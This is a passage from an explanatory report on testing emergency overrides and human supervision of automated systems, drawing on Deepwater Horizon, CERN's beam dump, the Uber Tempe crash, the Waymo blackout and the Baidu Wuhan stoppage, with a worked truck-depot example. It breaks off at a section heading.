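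The crew tested the ram regularly while it was in service. The ram had two hydraulic circuits, a low-pressure one for closing on an empty well and a high-pressure one for cutting pipe in an emergency. Engineering Services' *Deepwater Horizon RBS 8D BOP MUX Control System Report* (2014), which the CSB commissioned, found that the regular tests did not include the high-pressure circuit, where the miswired valve was. Industry guidance called for operating every "component" weekly, but companies usually took "component" to mean the whole ram, so a low-pressure test satisfied the guidance.

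Somebody had probably rebuilt the valve on the rig. Transocean, the rig's owner, had issued instructions in 2002 that included a test of powering both coils together. The miswired valve would have failed that test, but the CSB found no record that anyone had run it.

Engineering Services also found no evidence that anyone had tested the deadman's critical parts before the equipment went down to the Macondo well. The control system could not report the condition of the batteries on the seabed, and the crew could not use it to test the four computers separately. The deadman as a whole could therefore have passed a test even if three of the computers had failed.

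A study for the US offshore regulator warned in 2003 that the first sign of a broken deadman would be its failure in an emergency. In the same year, the ram cut a 6⅝-inch pipe that was too large for it according to the manufacturer's guide. The CSB accepted this as evidence that the ram could sometimes cut such pipe, but not that it could do so reliably. The crew used pipe of that size throughout the drilling, though not on the day of the explosion.

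### What the investigators' tests revealed

Engineers raised the pods in the weeks and months after the explosion. Neither pod completed the deadman sequence correctly. The yellow pod's valve would not open, and the blue pod's 27-volt battery was too weak to power its valves.

The formal tests that began in November 2010 seemed to contradict this. The yellow pod completed the sequence all three times, although the ram closed late the first time. Testers also reported that the valve opened with both coils powered.

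Part of the confusion came from a switch on the test equipment, which powered one coil when testers thought it was powering both, and vice versa. After discovering this, investigators reinterpreted the results and found that the valve had always opened with one coil powered and, with one exception, had stayed shut with both.

The battery voltage was also misleading, because it hardly falls as the batteries drain and can recover once nothing is drawing current. The first battery test used no load, and a later one used an unrealistic load. Testers didn't find that one of the yellow pod's 9-volt batteries had failed until they drew a realistic current.

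This explained the three successes. The CSB concluded that the weak battery had died during the first run and stayed dead for the next two, so the other coil could open the valve each time. In 2012 the board's engineers deliberately miswired a similar valve, which stayed closed with both coils powered and opened when they cut the power to one.

The same thing probably happened on the night of the explosion. Batteries deliver less power in the cold, and the sea around the pod was at about 2°C, while the tests took place indoors at about 21°C. The pod's electronics kept the battery somewhat warmer than the water, but a battery that failed in the tests had probably failed on the seabed too. Engineering Services thought it less likely that both computers worked but acted more than a quarter of a second apart, which could have opened the valve in short bursts.

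Investigators found missing, broken and disconnected wires in the blue pod. The CSB believes these faults falsely indicated a loss of power and communication from the rig. The pod therefore began monitoring for a loss of hydraulic pressure, and this monitoring drained the 27-volt battery before the real emergency.

Minutes before the deadman acted, the crew had stopped the flow by closing a different ram, which seals around the pipe. This left much higher pressure inside the pipe than outside, which most likely buckled the pipe. When the shear ram's blades closed, they punctured the pipe, and the oil and gas began to flow again.

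Different conditions would have revealed each of these problems.

| Problem | Test that could miss it | Condition that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow pod's coils working against each other | Powering one coil at a time, or closing the ram at low pressure | Powering both coils together, as in an emergency |
| Flat 9-volt battery | Measuring its voltage with no load | Drawing a realistic current at seabed temperature |
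| Blue pod's wiring | Running the whole deadman, which needs only one working computer | Testing each computer alone, and cutting power and hydraulic pressure one after the other, in both orders |
| Blades unable to cut off-centre pipe | Closing the ram with no pipe in it | Modelling or trial cuts with the pipe off-centre |

The first row shows that testing each redundant part alone may not be enough. The reversed wiring would have passed separate tests of the coils, but testing them only together could miss a dead coil in a correctly wired valve. The maker's procedure for rebuilt valves therefore included both tests.

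The maker's factory test would also have exposed the blue pod's wiring fault, because the pod would have acted too early. The test covers each computer separately, removing power and hydraulic pressure in turn to check that the deadman does not act until both are gone.

After the accident, a revised industry standard required crews to test the deadman by removing electrical power and hydraulic supply. But it did not require a separate test of each computer, so the CSB warned in 2014 that equipment with the same faults could still pass.

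### The Large Hadron Collider's beam dump

Operators at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, routinely use their emergency system, unlike the Deepwater Horizon's crew. They trigger it at the end of every planned run of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and computers analyse each use before operators may restart the beam.

The LHC sends two beams of protons around a 27-kilometre ring. *Design and behaviour of the Large Hadron Collider external beam dumps* (2021) puts the energy of each beam at 539 megajoules for the operating period that began in 2022. Dumping a beam is the only safe way to get rid of it. Fast kicker magnets switch on during a 3-microsecond gap in the beam and help steer it out of the ring. Other kickers spread it over a carbon block at the end of a channel about 700 metres long. Many dump requests come from automatic protection systems, so the dump system is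 not purely a human override, but the method of checking it would suit one.

*Experience with the LHC Beam Dump Post-Operational Checks System* (Uythoven, Axensalva and colleagues, 2009) explains why CERN checks every dump. The dump system has to meet the strictest of four safety integrity levels. A reliability study confirmed that it does, but only if it is "as good as new" at the start of each run. In the depot's formula, the test interval is one run, and the coverage has to include the redundant parts.

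Engineers first fired the kickers five times at each of 18 beam energies to learn what a normal pulse looks like. After each dump, one set of tests checks the new pulses against fairly loose limits, such as 600 nanoseconds on timing. A second set allows only 50 nanoseconds and uses separate reference values for each magnet.

The tighter limits soon proved useful. After maintenance on the kickers, the second set of checks reported a fault, although the magnets still seemed to fire correctly. Engineers eventually found two badly connected trigger cables. Four cables served two switches, and this redundancy had hidden the fault except for a timing change of about 50 nanoseconds. Pulse timing normally varies by more than twice that between beam energies, so nobody would have noticed the change without comparing pulses at the same energy.

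If a check fails, software blocks new beam until an authorised expert resets it. *External Post-Operational Checks for the LHC Beam Dumping System* (Magnin, Baggiolini and colleagues, 2011) explains that the type of failure determines which expert may reset it. The engineer in charge can skip a failed item on a separate list of checks done before each run, so that list is not fully fail-safe.

Magnin and colleagues also describe a wrong setting introduced during maintenance. In one test mode, it made the magnets fire a full turn of the beam too early. The pulses had the right shape, the triggers were synchronised and no detector picked up stray particles, but a screen in front of the carbon block showed the beam landing much too high. Only the check on where the beam landed revealed the error. When the paper was published, CERN was still evaluating that check and did not yet count it in the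 overall verdict.

Missing data from instruments or the network caused most alarms. Blocking the beam whenever data are missing is the safe choice, but at the depot the same rule would park working trucks whenever a log failed to upload. *Beam dump and abort gap* reports that in early operation the automatic checks caught every failure of the dump system. That is encouraging, but the count may have left out failures that no check detected.

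The depot could copy much of this when it parks its trucks by radio each evening. Each truck would record when the command arrived, when the relay opened, when the air pressure fell and how quickly it slowed. It would compare these figures with those from its earlier stops at the same load, as CERN compares pulses at the same energy. If the brakes normally take hold after 0.30 s but one evening take 0.36 s, the truck still stops within 8 metres, but a mechanic should find out why before it drives again.

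Measurements of each stop cannot reveal every kind of wear. CERN replaced both of the LHC's original beam dumps in 2018 after ten years of use. According to *Decommissioning and post-irradiation examination of the LHC beam dumps* (2025), endoscope inspections and tests on samples had raised concerns about the carbon materials in their cores. When engineers later took a dump apart, they found that both of its extruded graphite discs had cracked, although CERN reports that most of the other graphite was in good condition. Similarly, a truck with a cracked brake lining may still stop within the limit, so a depot mechanic has to take the wheels off from time to time to check.

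## Checking that the human supervisor would notice and act

A full-path test covers everything from the key to the brakes, but the supervisor knows in advance that a truck will need stopping. On a quiet night shift nobody gives that warning, and the supervisor has to notice a truck rolling towards a parked van before using the override. A depot can therefore pass the test and still have no working override because the supervisor has stopped looking.

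Supervisors can also fail in other ways. After the trucks have run well for months, an operator may watch the screens without expecting anything to go wrong. An operator who has not steered a truck remotely since training may see the problem but respond clumsily. The camera may show the truck but not the person behind the trailer, or show both too late. An operator who got an angry call from the shift manager after their last needless stop may hesitate next time. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs validation, including its timing and the ways it can fail.

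### The 2018 crash in Tempe

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software relied on an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The software detected 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, but it withheld braking for one second in case of a false alarm and did not alert the operator during that second.

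The NTSB found that the operator's phone had streamed a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. The last look down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

The operator's longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes earlier on the same stretch of road, without incident. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand and had received a reward for good performance a few months before. Uber based such rewards on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which required anyone to check where the operator was looking.

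Uber could check on its operators because a camera in each car faced them. The company told investigators that managers spot-checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation, but it could not document how often. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings.

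Random checks work better than checks prompted by reports, which cannot show how common a problem is and miss people whom nobody reports. If a depot operator uses a phone on a third of shifts, a manager who reviews five randomly chosen shifts in full has an 87% chance of seeing it.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person's main job was to note unusual events on a laptop, but the NTSB pointed out that this person could also spot hazards and remind the driver to pay attention. When testing resumed, Uber put two people in each car again and installed a camera system to monitor the driver. If the driver looks away for several seconds, the system sounds a chime and sends the supervisor a report.

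### What recent experiments found

The Tempe operator broke a clear rule. But supervision also deteriorates in people who follow the rules and know that researchers are watching them.

In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 45 people make five 25-minute simulator drives, a day or two apart. The car steered and braked by itself, but the driver had to supervise it. A monitor warned drivers if they looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within any 30-second period.

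For 22 of the drivers, the car worked perfectly until near the end of the fifth drive. It then ignored a 10 km/h sign and a construction barrier 50 metres beyond it, while its display still showed the automation as active. Nineteen of the 22 intervened only after passing the sign. Eight of those 19 came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit the barrier. The share of time these drivers spent looking away from the road had stayed at about 20% throughout the study. Their individual glances away seemed to get longer, but the researchers did not test that trend statistically.

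The other 23 drivers used a car that asked them to take over five times per drive. They trusted it less, and Nkusi and colleagues concluded that such requests help sustain monitoring and improve interventions. The two groups took part months apart, so other differences may have contributed to the result. Still, it suggests that a supervisor who has to act fairly often will be better prepared to intervene than one who only watches.

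Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, found that people monitoring a simulated autopilot responded more slowly after longer waits. Twelve volunteers watched the autopilot for 90 minutes and judged whether each of its changes was correct. The changes came between 8 and 92 seconds apart, whereas a depot operator may wait days for an emergency.

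Supervisors who check finished work can still miss errors, even though they have more time than those who watch a moving vehicle. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Asking supervisors whether they feel in control is therefore a poor way to check whether they would notice an error.

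A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly, so a depot shouldn't rely on one frightening incident to keep its operators alert. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the task straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving experiment with 20 people per group, found that trust fell after the automation failed but was rising again within ten seconds of the end of the second failure.

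### Why the number of overrides is ambiguous

Most control rooms already count how often supervisors intervene. Suppose the depot's trucks make 20 errors a month that an operator should correct, usually by redirecting a truck rather than stopping it. If the operators catch 70% of them, the log shows 14 overrides that month, but a few months later it shows seven.

| | Errors | Share caught | Overrides | Errors missed |
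|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 20 | 70% | 14 | 6 |
| Later, if the trucks have improved | 10 | 70% | 7 | 3 |
| Later, if the operators catch less | 20 | 35% | 7 | 13 |

The log looks the same whether missed errors have halved or more than doubled. A rise in logged stops is just as hard to interpret, because the trucks may be making more errors, the operators may be catching more of them, or the operators may be stopping trucks that were doing nothing wrong.

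The depot can learn more by recording when staff discover each error. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies do this for work produced by AI systems, noting whether a person reviewed each output and whether any defect was found during the review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. If depot staff discovered a growing number of errors only from dented trailers, that would suggest that operators are missing more.

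A colleague can also review randomly chosen recordings. If the colleague finds ten errors and the operator corrected seven at the time, the operator's catch rate was about 70%, and the other three are near misses to discuss. But the colleague may miss the same errors as the operator, such as those in a corner no camera covers, and the true rate would then be lower.

### Inserting known errors into normal work

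The depot can measure the catch rate more directly by inserting errors itself. Test software shows the operator a realistic video in which a parked truck seems to be driving towards a van. The software records whether and when the operator presses stop, then tells them it was a test. The real truck must stay parked throughout, or the fake video could hide a real danger.

Airports have long checked whether baggage screeners notice threats by using threat image projection, which adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system reveals that the added item is fake, and the screener inspects the bag's image again without it.

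In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. This is good evidence that how well people detect inserted errors is related to how well they detect real ones. However, screeners found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons.

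If the depot inserts 50 errors over three months and its operators catch 35, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. If they catch only 28 of the next 50, their attention may have declined, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. With 200 inserted errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 63% to 76%.

The depot can use the measured catch rate to estimate from the override log how many errors the trucks made. If operators catch 70% of errors, 14 overrides imply about 20 errors, or between 17 and 25 if the rate could be anywhere from 56% to 81%. When overrides fall to seven, the depot can check whether operators still catch about 70% of the inserted errors. If they do, the trucks have probably improved. This works only if the inserted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones and the depot leaves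 tests and needless stops out of the override count.

Testers also need to measure the false alarm rate, because an operator who stops every truck catches every error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) combines the two rates using a measure from signal detection theory, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose two depot operators each catch 70% of inserted errors. One also stops trucks in 5% of harmless test scenes, which gives a d′ of about 2.2. The other stops them in 30%, which gives a d′ of about 1.0. The catch rate alone would not show that the first operator is better at telling errors from harmless scenes.

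Planted errors should enter the system at the same point as real ones. If the depot's software chooses which camera pictures the operator sees and misses 40% of errors, an operator who catches 70% of the rest catches only 42% overall. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the share of planted flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. It also proposes timing each stage, from the AI agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. At the depot, these timings would show whether the software or the operator first delayed a response.

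### What goes wrong with inserted errors

Operators may learn to recognise the tests. If the picture flickers whenever the depot's software inserts a video, they will catch every test without getting better at noticing real trouble. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners thought that about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the average score rose over four years, but they could not tell from the data whether screeners had become better at the task or had come to know the images. They advise replacing more images, starting with the easy ones, when the average score approaches 90%.

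The frequency of tests also affects the result, because people overlook rare things more often than common ones. The airport added a false item to 2.9% of bags, far more often than real bombs appear. This helps keep screeners alert, but the score measures their alertness only while the tests continue. The depot's operators need the radio stop only about six times in three months, so 50 inserted emergencies would outnumber the real ones by about eight to one. If the depot ran tests only in March, the result would be weak evidence of how alert operators are in November.

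Scoring individuals reliably takes many more tests than estimating a group average. An operator who has caught three of five inserted errors could have a true detection rate between 23% and 88%. To measure how well scores distinguish between screeners, Buser and colleagues used reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. While the average score was below 90%, about 100 images per screener in half a year gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images per screener in the first half-year and would have taken 728 in the last, more than any screener had seen.

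Some airports nevertheless reward or penalise screeners for their scores. At the depot, penalties for missed tests would encourage operators to stop trucks at the slightest doubt, and penalties for needless stops would discourage them from stopping when in doubt. Both would give operators a reason to warn each other when a test is coming. It would be safer to use the scores to improve the screens, shifts and training for everyone, and to discuss individual results privately.

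### Monitoring attention

A camera can monitor a supervisor's attention all day, whereas inserted errors test it only a few times a week. The simplest camera systems track where the supervisor is looking and sound an alarm if they look away for longer than a set time. With the five-second limit from the simulator study, an alarm in the Tempe car would have sounded about a second before impact, too late for the car to stop, which took about two seconds. But it would also have sounded 23 minutes earlier, when the supervisor looked away for 26.5 seconds. Such an alarm may be more useful for revealing a habit of looking away than for preventing an imminent collision.

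A supervisor can also look at a screen without understanding what it shows. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded gaze and heart activity, and neither reliably distinguished the tasks in which people fixed a hidden error from those in which they missed it. Time was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for the errors they fixed and 5.8 minutes for those they missed. Participants who fixed the error also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so a monitor that treated a pause in typing as inattention could penalise the most careful people. Ficarella and colleagues predicted response times from eye movements better than chance, but a study of 12 people is far from enough evidence for a control room to rely on an alarm based on this method.

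False alarms are a serious problem because supervisors are inattentive for only a small part of a shift. Suppose a depot operator is inattentive for 2% of an eight-hour shift, and a monitor that checks every minute detects 90% of the inattentive minutes but wrongly flags 5% of the attentive ones. It would raise about nine correct alarms and 24 false ones. *Requirements for Monitoring Inattention of the Responsible Human in an Autonomous Vehicle* (DiMatteo, Berry and Czarnecki, 2020) warns that people learn to ignore such a monitor. It argues that if designers found a form of alert that stays effective when repeated, they could accept many false alarms in order to miss fewer lapses.

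A camera pointed at someone's face all day is also intrusive, and it may record illness, distress or private conversations. The depot could process the pictures inside the console, record only when each long look away happened and how long it lasted, and delete those records after a few weeks. Staff should know in advance who can see the records and why. If operators think the camera is there to catch them out, they may cover it or face the screen without watching.

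### Exercises in taking over

An attentive operator still needs the skill and time to act. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites an analysis of many earlier studies, which found that as automation took over more of a task, routine performance improved but people became less aware of the situation and worse at taking over after a failure.

The depot can test this with timed exercises. While an operator works normally at a console, a simulated truck stops responding to its obstacle sensor without warning. The trainer records how long the operator takes to notice, to press stop, and then to steer the truck clear of the fire lane. The slowest responses matter more than the average. The depot's time budget allowed 1.5 seconds for noticing and pressing stop, so an operator who takes four seconds lets the truck travel 12.5 metres further than the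 budget allowed.

Exercises should follow a long stretch of ordinary supervision, because a fresh operator will do better. DiMatteo and colleagues describe an experiment in which 168 people either drove a simulated car in gusting wind or supervised a self-driving one for 30 minutes. Everyone then drove manually for four minutes, having been warned to expect an emergency. Those who had been supervising crashed more often, even though their first 30 minutes had been easier.

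The depot can also compare exercises at different points in a shift to find out when performance starts to fall. European rules allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over that time. Adopting the same limit would therefore not replace these comparisons.

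Some exercises should remove the operator's usual aids. In an illustrative calculation, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* describes an organisation that detects 91% of errors with its automatic checker but only 50% without it. If the depot's software highlights trucks that behave oddly, operators who practise only with the highlights may miss those trucks when a fault disables the highlighting.

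To find out whether operators would dare to stop a real truck at the busiest hour, the depot has to look at what happened after past stops, especially needless ones, because a simulator can't show this. If a manager questioned the operator each time but never asked about trucks that nobody stopped, operators will have concluded that it is safer for them not to stop a truck. The depot can promise in writing not to discipline anyone for a stop made in good faith, then ask operators anonymously whether they believe it. After the Tempe crash, Uber introduced a system that let any employee report a safety concern and request a halt to testing.

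### Whether human oversight works

Researchers disagree about how much all this can achieve. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations can make oversight effective by design if they explicitly assign it to trained people and give them enough information, time and control. They would judge the result by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Herrmann adds that a well-designed system should not need constant monitoring or routine correction, and that people should be able to intervene easily when needed.

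Sceptics argue that some oversight requires more than people can do and may mainly provide someone to blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor designs can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it.

The Tempe crash supports both sides. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A critique published by Visual Expert objects that this blamed the operator despite the agency's findings about the company. The objection has merit, because the NTSB itself wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and Uber had relied on one person to do that. But this operator had the means to prevent the crash, and random checks of the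 recordings could have revealed the phone use months earlier.

The experiments are also inconclusive. In the coding study, participants fixed 28% of hidden errors in the first round and, after researchers showed them their results, still only 51% in the second. The improvement suggests that feedback helps, although practice may explain part of it.

The evidence for effective oversight would be stronger if supervisors consistently caught a high share of realistic, unannounced errors over several months, and if the same machines had fewer accidents with a supervisor than without one. The sceptics' case would be stronger if supervisors still caught few errors despite good screens, training and staffing, or if companies regularly disciplined them after accidents that no supervisor could have prevented.

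A depot can investigate that last possibility after each missed error by playing the same recording, at normal speed and on the same screen, to several rested operators who know that something will go wrong. If most of them also press stop too late, the operator on duty had no real chance, and the depot needs to change the equipment or slow the trucks down. If nearly all of them stop the truck in time, the next step is to find out what was different that night, such as a long shift, a distraction, or [a queue of other trucks waiting for help].

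## Checking that remote operators can answer when many machines call at once

Even an alert, well-trained operator can respond too late when many trucks are waiting for help. The depot's trucks signal for help when they cannot determine how to proceed, for example when a fallen pallet blocks a lane, and stand still until a remote operator answers. The manager can test the response time every morning by making one truck signal for help and timing the reply. Somebody usually answers within seconds, and the check passes.

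But a remote team can pass the morning check for years and still fail in its first real emergency, because the check covers only a truck with a problem of its own. On ordinary days, requests have unrelated causes, so they are spread over the day. A power cut or a flood gives many trucks the same problem at once, and it may also damage the network that carries their requests.

### The San Francisco blackout

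On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request a remote worker's confirmation that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a sudden spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for a reply.

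City officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some cars must have stopped more than once, because Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000. Accounts that describe these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars therefore overstate the number of cars.

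Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and first responders moved two more, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. SFCTA (2026), the city's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves.

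The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could usually handle a dark traffic signal, but they don't show whether a firefighter could get a stalled car moved.

KQED reports 70 remote operators for Waymo's roughly 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43. It is unclear whether the 70 are all the operators Waymo employs or only those on shift at one time. SFCTA lists the ratio of operators to vehicles among the details that Waymo declined to disclose at a city hearing in March 2026.

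### What Waymo changed and what the city still wanted

Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked well enough in smaller outages. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, so cars don't have to request confirmation at each dark signal. It also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training, set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first, and improved staffing for major incidents.

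The message to the fleet is probably the most useful of these changes, because it prevents requests instead of answering them faster. But it only helps with dark traffic signals. Cyprus Mail quotes the engineer Philip Koopman, who wants regulators to demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

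City officials were not satisfied either. Waymo could not tell them how many extra staff it had hired, and it would not commit to connecting its software to the city's notices about areas to avoid. The fire department complained that remote operators sometimes cannot move a stalled car even when firefighters get through to them, so the firefighters have to move it themselves. Myrna Melgar, one of the city's elected supervisors, called the support system "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

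A few months after the blackout, officials from San Francisco and Austin told federal regulators that Waymo had backslid on some earlier improvements and that reaching a person could take up to three minutes. This is weaker evidence than the public hearing because it comes from Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*, which summarises a WIRED report of a private meeting.

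### How the depot's queue behaves

Each of the depot's 50 trucks sends 0.6 help requests an hour on average, for a total of 30. An operator needs two minutes for each request, so two operators can handle 60 an hour and are busy half the time.

Trucks still have to wait sometimes, because requests arrive unevenly. If requests come at random and some take much longer than others, as the standard queueing formula assumes, a truck has a one-in-three chance of finding both operators busy. Trucks that have to wait do so for an average of 1/(60 − 30) of an hour, or two minutes. The average wait over all requests is therefore 40 seconds.

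Suppose a power cut darkens the yard and every working truck requests help three times as often. At first, 90 requests arrive an hour and the operators can serve only 60, so the backlog grows by one truck every two minutes. The growth slows because waiting trucks make no new requests. If n trucks are stopped, the others make 1.8 × (50 − n) requests an hour, which falls to 60 when n is about 17. The backlog then stops growing, with a third of the fleet stopped and each new request waiting almost 15 minutes.

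If requests had only doubled, the average wait would have settled at about four minutes. A manager who saw the team cope with that could easily conclude it could handle a bigger surge too, and Waymo's experience with smaller outages may have been similarly misleading.

Problems may also take longer to solve in an emergency. If each request takes three minutes instead of two, the two operators can handle only 40 an hour. Nearly 28 trucks then stand still, and the average wait is about 39 minutes.

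Extra operators make a large difference. The table shows where the queue settles when requests triple and each takes two minutes.

| Operators | Average wait | Trucks waiting or getting help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 minutes | 17 |
| 3 | 2.5 minutes | 6 |
| 4 | 32 seconds | 3 or 4 |

On a normal day, though, four operators would be busy with requests only a quarter of the time, so a manager who judged staffing by daily figures might send two of them home. The depot could instead keep two at the consoles and train two people in the office next door to join them within minutes. Like Waymo, it could also prevent some requests. If one instruction to all the trucks halved the requests in a surge to 45 an hour, two operators could keep up.

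### California's 30-second rule

California now requires companies that run driverless cars to answer police, firefighters and dispatchers quickly. The legislature passed the rule in 2024, the state's motor vehicle department adopted matching regulations in April 2026, and the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026).

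*SB 1246*, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires each company to staff a dedicated emergency line so that a remote operator picks up within 30 seconds. The operator must know the state of all the company's vehicles on the road and be able to immobilise a car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. A recorded greeting or a receptionist would not be enough. Taxis must also have a voice link through which an official standing beside the car can reach an operator within 30 seconds.

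The department may not renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies. But the statute doesn't require a test under load, and an answer within 30 seconds is hard to guarantee during a surge. If the fire brigade's calls joined the depot's ordinary queue, 26% of them would wait longer than that even on a normal day. In a surge, about 61% would wait more than 30 seconds even if they went to the front of the queue, because both operators would be busy and the caller would have to wait for one to finish. The depot therefore needs someone who only answers the emergency line, or a rule that operators break off other work when it rings.

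An operator who is guiding one truck around a pallet must also be able to use the radio stop on another truck without first closing the request from the first.

In September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1246, which keeps the 30-second rule and adds duties that start in July 2028. Companies must then have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions identified in their own planning and hazard analysis, and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. They must also notify local emergency dispatchers of a fleet-wide failure. Courts may also impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician.

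An early draft of the law would have required one remote worker for every three vehicles. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that this ratio ignores how often vehicles need help, and the final law omits it. The depot's figures support the objection, since it has 25 trucks per operator whether the average wait is 40 seconds or 15 minutes. Still, an inspector can check a ratio by counting people, while the new capacity requirement depends on the company's own estimate of its worst day.

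The duty to respond immediately also has an exception for when a wider telecoms failure, outside the company's direct control, cuts off the car's mobile connection. The exception is reasonable, but an earthquake could cause such a failure, so a company could meet its legal duties and still be unreachable when the city most needed it.

### The Wuhan stoppage

In San Francisco, the cars were still in contact with Waymo, but the staff could not keep up. When Baidu's taxis halted in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, the connection may have failed. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and later blamed a system failure, according to Caixin's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026).

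A passenger named Lu was stuck in a Baidu robotaxi on Wuhan's ring road for nearly two hours. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* reports that Lu called the in-car emergency system useless. Lu's video shows the system repeatedly disconnecting calls to the number on the rear-seat screen. According to Lu in Wang (2026), *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, the app kept showing the trip as active, and the car left the main carriageway only after the emergency system responded.

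FintecDaily reports that another passenger pressed the emergency button after waiting ten minutes, and an agent answered within about 10 to 20 seconds, blamed a network fault and told the passenger to get out. The emergency call worked for some passengers and failed for others, so a test from a single car that evening might well have passed.

The remedy depends on the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. If that breakdown also cut off the emergency calls, it was a common-cause failure, and the calls need a separate route. If too many passengers were calling at once, Baidu needs more staff or a better queue. According to FintecDaily, an official at the city's transport bureau promised in April to publish the findings of its investigation,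 but the cause remains unconfirmed.

The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that regulators stopped issuing new permits nationwide, told local governments to review safety, and suspended Baidu's service in Wuhan. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that the review ended in late June and that some cities then began issuing permits again. Both articles rely on unnamed sources. By August, passengers could again book Baidu's taxis in some outer districts of Wuhan.

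China has also published a mandatory safety standard for automated driving, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The announcement did not present the standard as a response to Wuhan. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the review or the standard addresses the fault that stopped the cars.

### What the depot should measure every day

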